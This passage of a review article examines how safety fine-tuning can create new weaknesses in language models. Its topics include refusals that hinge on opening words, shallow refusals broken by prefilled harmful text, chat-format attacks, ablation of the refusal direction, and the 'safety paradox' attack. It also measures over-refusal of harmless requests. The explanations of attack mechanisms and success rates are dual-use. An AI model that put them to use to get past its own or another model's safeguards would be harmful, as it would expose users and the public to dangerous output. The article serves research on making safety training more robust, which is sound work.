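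They also found that training the same model against jailbreaks cut its sycophancy by more than half and its frustration score to 0.8, although its compliance with a separate set of harmful requests did not improve (51%, compared with 49% before). They think robustness carries over when two situations call for the same response and can backfire when the situations call for opposite ones. The 38-point rise in compliance is larger than any gap that the random seed alone caused in Cao and colleagues' runs. But it comes from a single model, and Gautam and colleagues' jailbreak results varied enough between models that they recommend a larger test.

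## Refusals that depend on surface wording and format

Ordinary safety fine-tuning can also give a model new weaknesses, even without any training against attacks. A model learns when to refuse from examples. If the harmful requests in those examples share a feature unrelated to harm, such as an opening word, the model may come to rely on that feature. Researchers call the link between the feature and harmful requests a spurious correlation, and the model's reliance on it a shortcut. The model may then answer a harmful request that lacks the feature and refuse a harmless one that has it.

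In *Safety Mirage*, Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025) found a shortcut of this kind in models that take both images and text. They worked mainly with LLaVA-1.5, an open 7-billion-parameter model, and VLGuard, a public set of images and questions for safety fine-tuning.

### One word that separated the data

Safety fine-tuning on a set like VLGuard minimises a loss with two parts:

$$\min_\theta\; \ell_u(\theta; D_u) + \gamma\,\ell_r(\theta; D_r)$$

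Here $\theta$ is the model's weights, $D_u$ is the set of unsafe questions, each with a refusal as its target answer, and $D_r$ is the set of harmless questions with ordinary answers. $\gamma$ sets how much the harmless questions count in the loss. The loss depends only on how probable the model makes the target answers, not on why it refuses, so any feature that separates the two sets of questions will help lower the loss.

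In VLGuard, the opening word separates them well. One common question word opens more than 80% of the safe questions, and another opening word appears only in unsafe ones. These invented counts for 2,000 training questions show how far a model could get with the opening word alone:

| Opening word | Harmless questions (target: an answer) | Unsafe questions (target: a refusal) |
|---|---|---|
| Word A | 820 | 40 |
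| Word B | 0 | 560 |
| Any other word | 180 | 400 |

A model that answers every question opening with word A and refuses all the others is right 1,780 times out of 2,000, or 89% of the time, without using the picture or the rest of the question. If the model gave refusal a 50% chance every time, its average loss on the choice between answering and refusing would be 0.69. Adjusting that chance based only on the opening word would lower the loss to 0.26, and only this remaining loss can train the model to recognize harm.

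Even if a real model learns something about harm instead of following such a crude rule, the opening word can still determine whether it refuses a borderline request.

### What the tuning gained and what it added

The share of VLGuard's unsafe test questions to which LLaVA gave unsafe answers fell from 64% to 0.2% after safety fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues then reworded the unsafe questions to begin with a word that was common in the safe questions. The attack success rate was 29% with one rewording per question, above 50% with three, and close to 90% with many. Paraphrases without that word remained ineffective, so rewording alone does not explain the result.

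An attack counted as successful if any rewording got an unsafe answer, so the success rate would rise with more tries on almost any model. This makes comparison with the original model essential. In the table, the cue for unsafe questions is the opening word common among safe questions, and the cue for harmless questions is the word found only in unsafe questions. The last column shows results for unlearning, the remedy Chen and colleagues propose.

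| | Original model | After safety fine-tuning | After unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe questions answered, as written | 64.3% | 0.2% | 1.3% |
| Unsafe questions answered, one rewording with the cue | 74.4% | 24.7% | 5.1% |
| Unsafe questions answered, any of three rewordings | 90.3% | 55.0% | 10.2% |
| Harmless questions refused, as written | 0.4% | 4.5% | 1.3% |
| Harmless questions refused, one rewording with the cue | 0.4% | 91.8% | 7.6% |

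(Chen and colleagues report 29% for a single rewording in one place and 24.7% in another.)

Fine-tuning made the model safer on unsafe questions, even those containing the cue, but it also made refusals depend much more on the cue. The original model refused 5.7% of the unsafe questions as written and 3.6% with the cue, while the tuned model refused 99.8% as written and 70.1% with the cue. The original model also gave more unsafe answers with the cue, but mainly because it gave fewer irrelevant replies.

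The harmless questions give the clearest evidence of a new weakness. The cue had no effect on the original model, but after tuning it made the model refuse nine in ten harmless questions. A larger LLaVA, with 13 billion parameters, did the same. A developer who tested only the questions as written would have seen 4.5% false refusals and almost no unsafe answers, and would probably have considered both results good.

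There is good evidence that the word itself is responsible. When Chen and colleagues masked it in the reworded unsafe questions, the probability of a refusal rose sharply, whereas blurring the pictures or changing their colours moved the rates by only about a point. They also tested a model trained on SPA-VL, another safety dataset with a different mix of opening words. The same word that had made the VLGuard model more likely to answer unsafe questions made the SPA-VL model more likely to refuse harmless ones, raising false refusals from about 39% to 79%. The training data are a much more likely explanation than the word's meaning, because the word had opposite effects on the two models.

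The attack success rates are less certain than the false refusal rates. An automated judge checked only whether an answer was relevant to the unsafe question, so relevant answers counted as unsafe even if they contained nothing dangerous. Some rewordings may also have made a question milder. The judging problem affects the last two rows much less, because counting refusals of harmless questions doesn't require judging harm.

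Testing with a well-known automated attack would have missed most of the weakness. When Chen and colleagues added a string of tokens optimised to draw out harmful answers, the tuned model gave unsafe answers to only 5.5% of the questions. But they had optimised the string on the original model with a single picture and question, so this was not a strong version of the attack.

### Unlearning instead of refusing

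Chen and colleagues argue that the refusals used as training targets are what tie the opening word to safety. They therefore replaced refusal training with machine unlearning, which tries to remove a model's knowledge of some material. In the version that worked best, the unsafe part of the loss becomes

$$\ell_u(\theta; D_u) = \mathbb{E}_{x\in D_u}\big[\,\|M_\theta(x) - c\,v\|_2^2\,\big]$$

where $M_\theta(x)$ is the model's internal activations on unsafe material $x$, $v$ is a random vector and $c$ sets its size. Training pushes the activations towards noise, so the model can no longer make much sense of the material. A second part of the loss keeps its behaviour on harmless questions close to what it was.

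Unlearning reduced both effects of the cues (last column of the table), and accuracy on four sets of ordinary picture questions fell by at most 1.8 percentage points. Another alternative, filtering unsafe material out of LLaVA's original training data, did not help, as the filtered model still gave unsafe answers to 66% of the unsafe questions.

The unlearned model refused only 5% of the unsafe questions and gave irrelevant answers to 94%. These answers keep dangerous information from the user without explaining why, and someone reading them might think the model is malfunctioning.

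Unlearning also doesn't correct the imbalance in the data. Its loss still treats the two sets of questions differently, and the opening word still distinguishes them. Unsafe answers rose from 1.3% to 5.1% with one cued rewording, and false refusals rose from 1.3% to 7.6%. Unlearning therefore seems to have weakened the shortcut without removing it.

### Safety data that cover less than the model can do

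A developer who knew about the opening words could balance them, but *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gives a reason to expect other gaps. Pre-training covers a much larger and more varied body of text than safety training does, so a model can understand requests in many forms that it has never learned to refuse. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt call this mismatched generalisation.

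One test put harmful requests into a common text encoding. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 34% of 32 such requests. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo did so for only 3%, but it mostly failed to understand the requests, and 91% of its replies were too unclear to classify. GPT-4's greater ability to understand encoded text exposed a weakness that its safety training had not covered.

Wei and colleagues also describe competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly and follow instructions, as well as to be safe, and a request can bring these goals into conflict. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 25% of the requests when instructions ruled out the usual forms of refusal, and to none when those instructions were reversed. This comparison shows that the conflict, and not merely a longer prompt, made the difference.

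Training against particular attacks left models vulnerable to others. Claude v1.3 resisted every role-play attack in the tests and even refused a harmless request presented in the same way. But for each of the 32 harmful requests, at least one of 28 attacks succeeded against it, and the same was true of GPT-4. Wei and colleagues expect larger models to have the same trouble, since the conflict comes from the training objective and new abilities make new forms of request possible. They argue for "safety-capability parity", where safety mechanisms are as sophisticated as the model they protect.

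Both models are now old, and Wei and colleagues could test their explanations only from the outside because they could not examine how OpenAI and Anthropic had trained the models. The weakness they explain also differs from LLaVA's. A model answers an encoded request because its safety training did not extend to such requests, whereas LLaVA refused harmless questions because of the training itself.

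### The first few words of an answer

A model can also learn a shortcut in its own answers. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found that Llama-2-7B-Chat began its replies to harmful requests with one of two stock refusal phrases 96% of the time. They wondered how much of the model's safety came from these openings.

When researchers began the answers of the model's base version with the start of a refusal, its rate of harmful answers on 330 requests fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. For the base version of Gemma-7B, the rate fell from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1%. Base models are trained on text that contains many refusals, so they can continue one that has been started for them. Safety training could therefore achieve most of its effect by changing only how an answer begins.

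The arithmetic of text generation allows this. The probability of a harmful answer $h$ to a request $x$ is

$$P(h \mid x) = P(h_1 \mid x)\times P(h_2, h_3, \dots \mid x, h_1)$$

where $h_1$ is the answer's first token. If training brings the first factor close to zero, the whole answer becomes very unlikely, even if the second factor has not changed at all. Qi and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment. To see whether real models had it, they measured how much the tuned and base models' predictions differed at each position in a harmful answer. The difference was largest over the first few tokens and much smaller after that.

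They attribute this to the training data. People who write example answers have no reason to begin a harmful answer and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so training almost never penalizes what it would write after one.

Llama-2-7B-Chat almost never gave harmful answers when it started its own answers. When Qi and colleagues supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the rate rose to 42%, and with 40 tokens it reached 57%. The base model's rate was 68.6%, which suggests that safety training changed how answers begin but left much of the old behaviour in place. This weakness is better described as left over from the base model than as created by safety training, although the training hid it from any test that lets the model start its own answers.

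Fine-tuning experiments also suggest that refusals depend heavily on the first few tokens of an answer. Training on 100 harmful examples raised the chat model's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 88.9%, and changed its predictions most at the start of the answer. When Qi and colleagues limited how much the predictions could change during training, with the strongest limits on the first five tokens, the rate rose to only 4.6%.

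*Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) describes a later experiment that tested an apologetic opening on both harmful and harmless requests. With this opening, the base version of Olmo-3-7B refused both kinds, including a request for help with stopping a computer program. A different opening, which the researchers had found while studying reasoning, made the model's refusals more selective.

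Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, explain why training concentrates on the start. Once a refusal has begun, even a base model can predict much of the rest, so those later tokens leave little for training to correct. Suppose that the base model gives the right next token a probability above $1-\epsilon$. Lyu and colleagues prove that

$$\|A_t\|_F < \sqrt{2\epsilon}$$

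where $A_t$ collects the derivatives of the predicted probabilities with respect to the model's raw scores at position $t$. When $\epsilon$ is small, these derivatives are small, and training hardly changes the predictions there. In the two Llama models they measured, however, later tokens had probabilities of only around 0.5. At that level the bound says very little. The measurements do support the general pattern, since probabilities rose steeply over the first few tokens and then stayed higher, but the proof describes a tidier model than the real ones.

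### A format that users can imitate

Developers usually fine-tune assistants on conversations with a fixed format, in which special tokens mark where each turn begins and who is speaking. The model learns to expect this format, but a user with enough control over the input may not have to follow it. *ChatBug* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) ran two tests on 520 harmful requests. One test left out the format, and in the other the user's input extended into the part reserved for the model's answer.

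| Model | Ordinary request | No chat format | Text in the model's turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 3.7% | 40.4% | 95.2% |
| Mistral | 22.9% | 55.6% | 90.4% |
| Llama-2 | 0.0% | 12.7% | 36.4% |
| Llama-3 | 0.0% | 50.0% | 94.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.3% | 76.9% | 66.0% |
| Gemini Pro | 2.1% | not possible | 91.0% |
| Claude 2.1 | 0.0% | not possible | 83.1% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.0% | not possible | 48.1% |

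The figures are attack success rates according to an automated classifier, and the last column gives the highest of three variants. Counting every answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success raised Vicuna's rate without the format from 40.4% to 90.6%, so many of those answers probably contained nothing harmful. Google's and Anthropic's services did not let users remove the format, but a company can block this route only when it controls the software around the model, which it can't do for users who run released weights themselves.

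For Vicuna and GPT-3.5, replacing the format with another was about as damaging as removing it, with attack success rates of 37.9% and 77.7%. Replacing it had much less effect on Mistral and the two Llama models. Llama-3 gave harmful answers to only 0.2% of requests in OpenAI's format and 1.5% in Vicuna's. Its refusals depended on the input looking like some kind of conversation, but not on the exact tokens from its training. Without any format, a request looks more like the plain text of pre-training.

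*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) offers a possible explanation. It reports that signs of a safety judgement in models' internal states appear mostly at the tokens that introduce the assistant's turn, rather than in the words of the answer. When those tokens were inserted again partway through an answer, the signs reappeared. Removing the format would remove the tokens where the model forms that judgement most clearly.

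Jiang and colleagues say that chat formats introduce the vulnerability, but they did not test the base models. Text in the model's turn works much like the openings supplied in Qi and colleagues' experiments, where the harmful behaviour predated safety training. *DeShortcut-Align* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) provides part of the missing comparison. It reports how often three reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, responded safely to harmful requests with and without the chat format, both before and after further safety training.

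On one set of requests, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 responded safely 35.1% of the time with the format and 34.5% without it. After supervised safety training, those figures rose to 99.0% and 77.7%. The training more than doubled the share of safe responses without the format, but it also widened the gap from 0.6 to 21.3 points. Averaged over three sets of requests, the gap grew from 1.2 to 12.8 points in this model and from slightly below zero to 7.6 in a 14-billion-parameter version. In Qwen3-4B, most of the gap existed before safety training, which raised it only from 13.8 to 15.8 points.

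### Whether deeper or more varied training helps

Qi and colleagues tried to make safety training affect later parts of an answer. They wrote 256 examples that pair a harmful request with a refusal, and in about half the training cases they placed up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer before the refusal. This taught the model to refuse even after it had begun a harmful answer. The success rate of attacks that supply the first 5 to 40 tokens of an answer fell from 42–57% to 3–5%. The success rate of an optimised suffix, which the new examples did not include, fell from 37% to 18%. The model's answers to ordinary instructions became only slightly worse.

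Lyu and colleagues later found a gap in this defence. They started Llama-2-7B-Chat's answer with the beginning of a refusal, followed by 25 to 100 tokens of harmful text. They compared the model after three kinds of further training.

| Further training | Harmful text at the start | Harmful text inserted later |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 75.3–84.3% | 76.6–85.8% |
| Recovery from a harmful start | 3.8–20.9% | 18.4–34.3% |
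| Recovery from text inserted at the model's weakest points | 6.5–21.2% | 2.7–5.9% |

Both kinds of recovery training helped a lot wherever the harmful text appeared. But training on harmful starts protected less well against harmful text inserted later in the answer, and both models still failed about a fifth of the time after a harmful start of 100 tokens. Lyu and colleagues conclude that a model must be able to recover at any point in its answer. Their results support this, though the main comparison covers one model from 2023.

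Other recent methods also affect later parts of an answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that training in stages made models suppress unsafe text more strongly throughout an answer. Average suppression between the 20th and 100th tokens rose from 3.3 to 9.0 on a logarithmic scale, and the models also resisted supplied openings better.

*ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model that assesses a request before it commits to a decision and writes a reply. In this design, safety training changes the whole assessment instead of just the first few tokens. But when the researchers overwrote the decision, the reply became safer or less safe to match, so the reply's safety still depends heavily on one point in the output.

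Reasoning models can have their own weak point at the start of their reasoning. In *First Token Matters* (2026), models that had apparently recognised a risk often lost their tendency to refuse when they began reasoning. Inserting a learned signal at that point improved safety, but helped less against some stronger attacks, which may prevent the model from recognising the harm.

More varied data should help if they make a shortcut unreliable. In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested the reverse by training Llama-3.1-8B to answer harmless requests that it had been refusing because of alarming keywords. When four keywords always came at the end, the model learned to disregard them there, and afterwards it failed to refuse only 5% of truly harmful requests. When the same keywords appeared in varying places, it failed to refuse 69%. The model had initially refused more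 than 90% of the harmless requests in both sets, so the difference came from how predictable the keywords were. Varying their positions changed the model's behaviour generally because it could no longer fit the data with a narrow rule. Each result comes from a single training run, but the contrast is large enough to suggest that safety data with fewer predictable features would also produce more general learning, although Wang and colleagues did not test this.

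Liu and colleagues tried to remove shortcuts from safety training. In an ordinary reinforcement learning run, the model's dependence on the chat format grew during the first 40 steps and then shrank, while its refusals of harmless questions with alarming keywords kept rising. After about 100 steps, the reward was near its maximum and the model had little left to learn from. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) proposes a related cause of these refusals: safety datasets repeatedly pair alarming keywords with the same stock refusals.

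To counter the keyword shortcut, they added harmless questions that contained the words most likely to trigger a refusal. To counter the format shortcut, they trained the model to give the same safe response when it could not see the format's tokens. The table shows the results for the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model after reinforcement learning. The gap is the average difference in safe responses with and without the format.

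| Training | Format gap | Harmless questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 6.5 points | 74.3% |
| With harmless questions containing alarming words | 12.9 points | 28.7% |
| With training that hides the format | 2.6 points | 70.0% |
| With both | 3.6 points | 31.0% |

Each remedy worked against the shortcut it targeted. But using the harmless questions alone doubled the model's dependence on format, apparently because keywords had become less useful and format was the other available cue. More varied data can therefore worsen one weakness while reducing another, and a developer who measured only false refusals would have counted this result as a success.

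Using both remedies avoided most of this problem. The resulting model also resisted two of three kinds of jailbreak better than the ordinary model did, and the third equally well, which is some evidence that it had not simply found a third shortcut. It still refused 31% of the harmless questions, compared with 1.7% before safety training.

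## Good judgement of harm as a weakness

LLaVA judged harm badly when it refused harmless questions because of their opening word. Some researchers argue that good judgement also helps attackers, because a model that can reliably tell harmful answers from harmless ones has the knowledge it needs to produce the harmful ones. If they are right, safety training can create a weakness by teaching a model to recognise harm from the meaning of a request, which developers want and most people would expect to make the model safer.

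### The alignment paradox

West and Aydin (2024) argue in *The AI Alignment Paradox* that the better developers align a model with their values, the easier they may make it for someone else to align it with opposing ones. Alignment training sharpens a model's distinction between good and bad behaviour. Once the model represents that distinction separately from everything else it has learned, an attacker may be able to reverse it while leaving the model's knowledge and fluency intact. West and Aydin call this sign inversion. It is less likely to work if the model's distinction is unclear.

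They sketch three attacks. An attacker with access to the weights could shift the model's internal activations, and one who can only write prompts could push the model into a persona with the opposite values. An attacker could also leave the model unchanged and have a second model rewrite its answers. The aligned model might help train the second one, because it readily corrects biased text and the second model can learn to reverse those corrections.

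The article is an opinion piece and reports no experiments. In a later test, reported in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), GPT-5.2 chose the misaligned option in under 1% of multiple-choice questions when told to be helpful, harmless and honest, and in 99% when asked what a misaligned AI would choose. The 99% shows only that GPT-5.2 can identify the misaligned answers, because it was asked for a prediction. The paradox also requires that better-aligned models be easier to make misaligned, which a test of one model cannot show.

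### Refusal along one direction

The best evidence that someone can switch off a safety behaviour separately from the rest of a model comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They gave each model 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, recorded its activations after each instruction and took the difference between the two averages:

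$$r = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{x\in H} a(x)\;-\;\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x\in S} a(x)$$

Here $H$ and $S$ are the harmful and harmless instructions, and $a(x)$ is the list of activations at one layer and one token position. Arditi and colleagues calculated $r$ for many layers and positions and kept the version that controlled refusals best on a separate set of instructions. Abbas and colleagues later used this refusal vector to attack adversarially trained models.

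When the researchers removed the component of every activation along $r$, the models answered many of the harmful requests they had refused. Adding $r$ made the models refuse harmless requests. One declined to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Refusal therefore depended on this direction, and adding it was enough to cause refusal.

Removing the direction hardly changed other abilities. In the largest model of each family, scores on tests of general knowledge, science and mathematics changed by at most 1.5 points. Scores on a test of truthfulness fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points, perhaps because it covers conspiracy theories and stereotypes, which are close to the topics models refuse. The computing for the procedure cost less than $5 for a 70-billion-parameter model.

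This fits West and Aydin's picture of a behaviour that someone can change in isolation, but it is weaker evidence on whether better alignment makes the change easier. Arditi and colleagues' figures for two model families allow a rough check of that second question. The table gives attack success rates on 159 harmful requests, with and without each model's standard system prompt.

| Model | Direct requests | Direction removed, system prompt kept | Direction removed, no system prompt |
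|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0.0% | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.5% | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.0% | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0% | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5% | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5% | 78.0% | 79.2% |

The Llama-2 models refused direct requests more reliably than the Qwen models. According to the paradox, they should have been easier to attack, but they were much harder to attack when the system prompt was included and, at two of the three sizes, somewhat harder without it. Six models from two families are too few to settle whether the paradox holds, and refusing reliably is not quite the same as having a clear internal distinction between what is harmful and what isn't.

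Later work has found more than one refusal direction. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) calculated separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of requests that are incomplete or beyond the model's abilities. The directions typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical. Yet adding any of them raised refusals of harmful and harmless requests in much the same way, so an attacker or a developer could treat them as one control. *Minionese* (2026) cites other work that found families of directions that can control refusal.

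Models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it. *HARC* (Chua, Wu et al., 2026) measured a harmfulness direction at the end of the request and a refusal direction just before the answer. In the later layers of Llama-3.1-8B, the two were nearly perpendicular. A persona jailbreak suppressed the refusal signal but left the harm signal in place, while a jailbreak that disguised requests as code suppressed both. Even when a harmful request did not produce the harm signal, the signal often appeared while the model was writing its harmful answer.

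Removing the refusal direction therefore breaks the connection between a model's judgement of harm and its refusal, rather than exploiting the model's good judgement. Harmless fine-tuning had much the same effect in Cao and colleagues' models.

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested more directly whether a clearer representation makes a behaviour easier to control. They pre-trained versions of a 1-billion-parameter model on the same clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, a forum known for abusive posts. Simple classifiers could detect toxicity slightly more accurately in the internal states of a model trained on some 4chan text. Such models were more toxic at first but easier to correct. With 10% 4chan text, a small adjustment to the activations cut the toxicity score from 49.5 to 16.3 out of 100. The same adjustment cut the score of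 the model trained only on clean text from 41.4 to 36.3.

A clearer distinction did give more control, as West and Aydin assume, but here the developer was the one using it. Li and colleagues did not push the models in the toxic direction, but they did try an optimised jailbreak, which succeeded about equally often against the model trained with 4chan text (82%) and the one trained without it (80%). Above 10% 4chan text, the models kept getting better at detecting toxicity while the corrected models became more toxic again, so control does not simply rise with detection.

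### Thirty models and one attack

Hoang, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Paradox*, claim to have found a version of the paradox in practice. Their attack uses a model's own safety judgement against it. They tried it with 520 harmful requests on 30 open models of up to 35 billion parameters, and measured how accurately each model sorted 596 requests into harmful and harmless. Across the models, the correlation between accuracy and attack success was 0.80, and it was 0.83 on a second set of harmful requests.

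General capability alone could produce this correlation. The models that judged harm poorly and resisted the attack were mostly old or small, such as Llama 2 7B and the smallest Qwen 3. The newest Qwen and Gemma models judged harm well, and the attack usually succeeded against them. If capability correlated at 0.9 with both accuracy and attack success, those two would correlate at $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$ with no other link between them. This is a realistic concern because *Safetywashing* (2024) found that about half of AI safety benchmarks closely track general capability. Hoang and colleagues do not report the correlation with capability held constant.

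A capable model may also be better at carrying out the attack's instructions, just as GPT-4 answered encoded requests that GPT-3.5 could not understand. Chua and colleagues found that the code-based jailbreak worked on 68.8% of requests to Llama-3.1-70B and 35.0% of those to the 8-billion-parameter version. But the effect of size depends on the attack. *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (2026) used other public jailbreaks and found that larger models in the Llama and Qwen families were much less vulnerable than smaller ones.

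### Deriving the paradox

Hoang and colleagues explain their results with Bayes' theorem. Take one harmful request. Let $Y=1$ if the model's reply is harmful, and let $Z=1$ if the model would flag the exchange as unsafe when asked to judge it. Three quantities matter:

- $p = P(Y=1)$ is the probability of a harmful reply to the direct request.
- $B = P(Y=1 \mid Z=1)$ is the probability that a reply is harmful, given that the model would flag it.
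- $J = P(Z=1 \mid Y=1)\,/\,P(Z=1 \mid Y=0)$ is the rate at which the model flags harmful replies divided by the rate at which it flags harmless ones.

A model with $J=1$ flags both kinds equally often, so its judgement is worthless. Bayes' theorem gives the share of flagged replies that are harmful and the share that are harmless:

$$B = \frac{P(Z=1 \mid Y=1)\,p}{P(Z=1)}, \qquad 1-B = \frac{P(Z=1 \mid Y=0)\,(1-p)}{P(Z=1)}$$

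Dividing the first by the second removes $P(Z=1)$:

$$\frac{B}{1-B} = J\cdot\frac{p}{1-p}$$

With $\text{logit}(q) = \log\frac{q}{1-q}$, taking logarithms gives

$$\text{logit}(B) = \text{logit}(p) + \log J$$

For example, suppose a model gives 10,000 replies, of which 1% are harmful, and it flags all 100 harmful replies and 1% of the 9,900 harmless ones. Then $J=100$, and 100 of the 199 flagged replies are harmful, so $B$ is about 50%. An attacker who could draw only from the flagged replies would get a harmful one about half the time, compared with 1% of the time by asking directly.

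If $p$ stays the same, a higher $J$ always means a higher $B$, and $B$ approaches 100% as $J$ grows without limit. Hoang and colleagues conclude that a model with perfect judgement would be maximally exploitable. But safety training is also meant to reduce $p$, and the result depends on which changes more:

| Model | $p$ | $J$ | $B$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 1% | 100 | 50% |
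| Better judgement, same refusals | 1% | 1,000 | 91% |
| Better judgement and better refusals | 0.01% | 1,000 | 9% |

In the last row the model's judgement is ten times sharper, but its harmful replies are a hundred times rarer, so $B$ falls. Better alignment therefore does not necessarily raise the risk, even if the theory of the attack is correct. The risk rises only when $J$ grows by a larger factor than the odds of a harmful reply shrink.

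The same reasoning applies to safety fine-tuning as a whole. On Neuwinger and colleagues' hostile prompts, tuning cut the odds of a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B by a factor of about 31. $J$ would have to grow by more than that factor during tuning for $B$ to be higher on those prompts than in the base model. Hoang and colleagues compared finished assistants with one another, so their results cannot show whether $J$ grows that much.

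### Training the judgement up and down

To separate judgement of harm from capability, Hoang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train two versions of each of four models. One version was rewarded for correctly labelling exchanges as harmful or harmless. The other received random rewards, which were meant to degrade its judgement. Scores on mathematics and general knowledge changed by less than one point.

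| Model | Accuracy: original | Improved | Degraded | Attack success: original | Improved | Degraded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 66.6% | 67.1% | 65.4% | 52.3% | 57.1% | 48.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 66.5% | 67.0% | 63.3% | 82.8% | 84.6% | 81.5% |
| Falcon3-7B | 74.3% | 81.5% | 70.6% | 19.6% | 31.2% | 18.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.4% | 81.9% | 71.0% | 81.1% | 90.3% | 24.4% |

In all four models, the attack worked best on the version with improved judgement and worst on the one with degraded judgement. If the training had made no difference, the chance of this order would be one in six for each model and about one in 1,300 for all four. Compared with the correlation, this is much better evidence that training a model to judge harm can make this attack more effective.

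Most of the effects were small, though. Degrading the judgement of the first three models reduced attack success by 1.3 to 3.4 percentage points, and 1.3 points is about seven requests out of 520. Attack success fell sharply only in Llama-3.1-8B, from 81.1% to 24.4%.

The equation helps to explain that fall. The original Llama gave harmful replies to 2.9% of direct requests. If the attack success rate is taken as $B$, then

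$$J = \frac{0.811/0.189}{0.029/0.971} \approx 144$$

After the random rewards, the direct rate was 1.2%, so

$$J = \frac{0.244/0.756}{0.012/0.988} \approx 27$$

The implied $J$ fell by a factor of more than five, as the theory requires. But $p$ fell too, although Hoang and colleagues describe the direct rate as unaffected. If $p$ had stayed at 2.9%, a $J$ of 27 would have given an attack success rate of about 44%. The rest of the drop in attack success came from the lower $p$, so random rewards seem to have changed more than the model's judgement. Both values of $J$ are rough, because the direct rates correspond to about 15 and 6 harmful replies.

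The measured accuracies are a poor guide to $J$. The original Qwen2.5-3B was less accurate than Llama (66.5% against 79.4%), but its figures imply a $J$ of about 400. One reason is that Hoang and colleagues measured accuracy on requests, while $J$ concerns replies. Another is that accuracy depends on both a model's ability to tell two things apart and its bias towards one answer. The effect of bias is clear in *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, where Gondil (2026) asked models to predict their own refusals. Llama 3.1 405B was better than GPT-5.2 at distinguishing the requests it would refuse from those it would answer, but it predicted refusal too often, so only 80.0% of its predictions were right, compared with 88.9% for GPT-5.2.

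### Does the attack draw from B?

To sample from $B$ literally, an attacker would collect many replies to a direct request, have the model judge them, and keep the ones it flags. Hoang and colleagues' attack instead uses a single prompt, so the theory applies only if the model's response resembles a draw from the flagged replies.

Research on simpler tasks gives reason to doubt this. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o to choose one option 70% of the time and another 30% of the time. It chose the first in all 200 calls, though it could state the correct proportions when asked. In three model families, instruction tuning made such sampling worse. A long reply to a harmful request is very different from a choice between two options, but the result shows that a model asked to follow a distribution may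 not do so.

More generally, a model's writing often doesn't match what it would judge to be correct. *RankAlign* (2025) measures this as the generator-validator gap, and *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (2026) reports a training method that narrows it. A model with a wide gap could judge harm accurately without using that judgement when it writes.

The results on larger models strain the theory further. Hoang and colleagues tested seven of them, including five closed models, and the attack succeeded on 83.0% of requests on average. The next best attack averaged 71.9%. An automated judge that agrees with human majorities about 88% of the time scored the replies. Part of the attack prompt only encourages the model to comply and does not involve its judgement. For six of the models, the researchers also tested that part alone and the attack without it:

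| Model | Direct requests | Compliance part alone | Attack without that part | Full attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.0% | 0.2% | 93.7% | 78.7% |
| GPT-5 Chat | 0.0% | 0.4% | 98.7% | 99.0% |
| GPT-5 | 0.0% | 0.2% | 31.7% | 33.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.6% | 82.5% | 39.0% | 93.7% |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.0% | 0.8% | 97.5% | 98.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.0% | 80.2% | 93.7% | 99.2% |

GPT-5 Chat gave no harmful replies to 520 direct requests. By the $3/n$ rule, $p$ could still be as high as 0.58%. At that rate, a 99.0% success rate would require a $J$ of about 17,000, so the model could flag no more than one harmless reply in 17,000. A lower $p$ would require an even larger $J$. Judgement that good is hard to believe, so the attack more likely works partly by other means, such as making a harmful reply look like part of a legitimate task.

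The Claude results also have a simpler explanation: the newer model may have been more susceptible to the compliance part of the prompt. Attack success rose from 78.3% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 93.7% on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Hoang and colleagues present such increases as evidence that better safety awareness makes models more vulnerable. But the compliance part alone succeeded on 82.5% of requests to the newer model, and the success rate of an unrelated attack that used the same part rose from 9.0% to 77.1% between the two versions.

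The researchers also removed a part of the prompt meant to engage the model's judgement. The attack's success rate fell from 78.7% to 1.0% on GPT-4o and from 98.5% to 57.7% on Qwen3 235B, but rose from 33.7% to 60.6% on GPT-5 and hardly changed on the other three models. The attack therefore seems to exploit safety judgement in GPT-4o and Qwen3 235B and to rely on other weaknesses in the other four. No independent replication or published rebuttal seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

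### Defences that use the judgement

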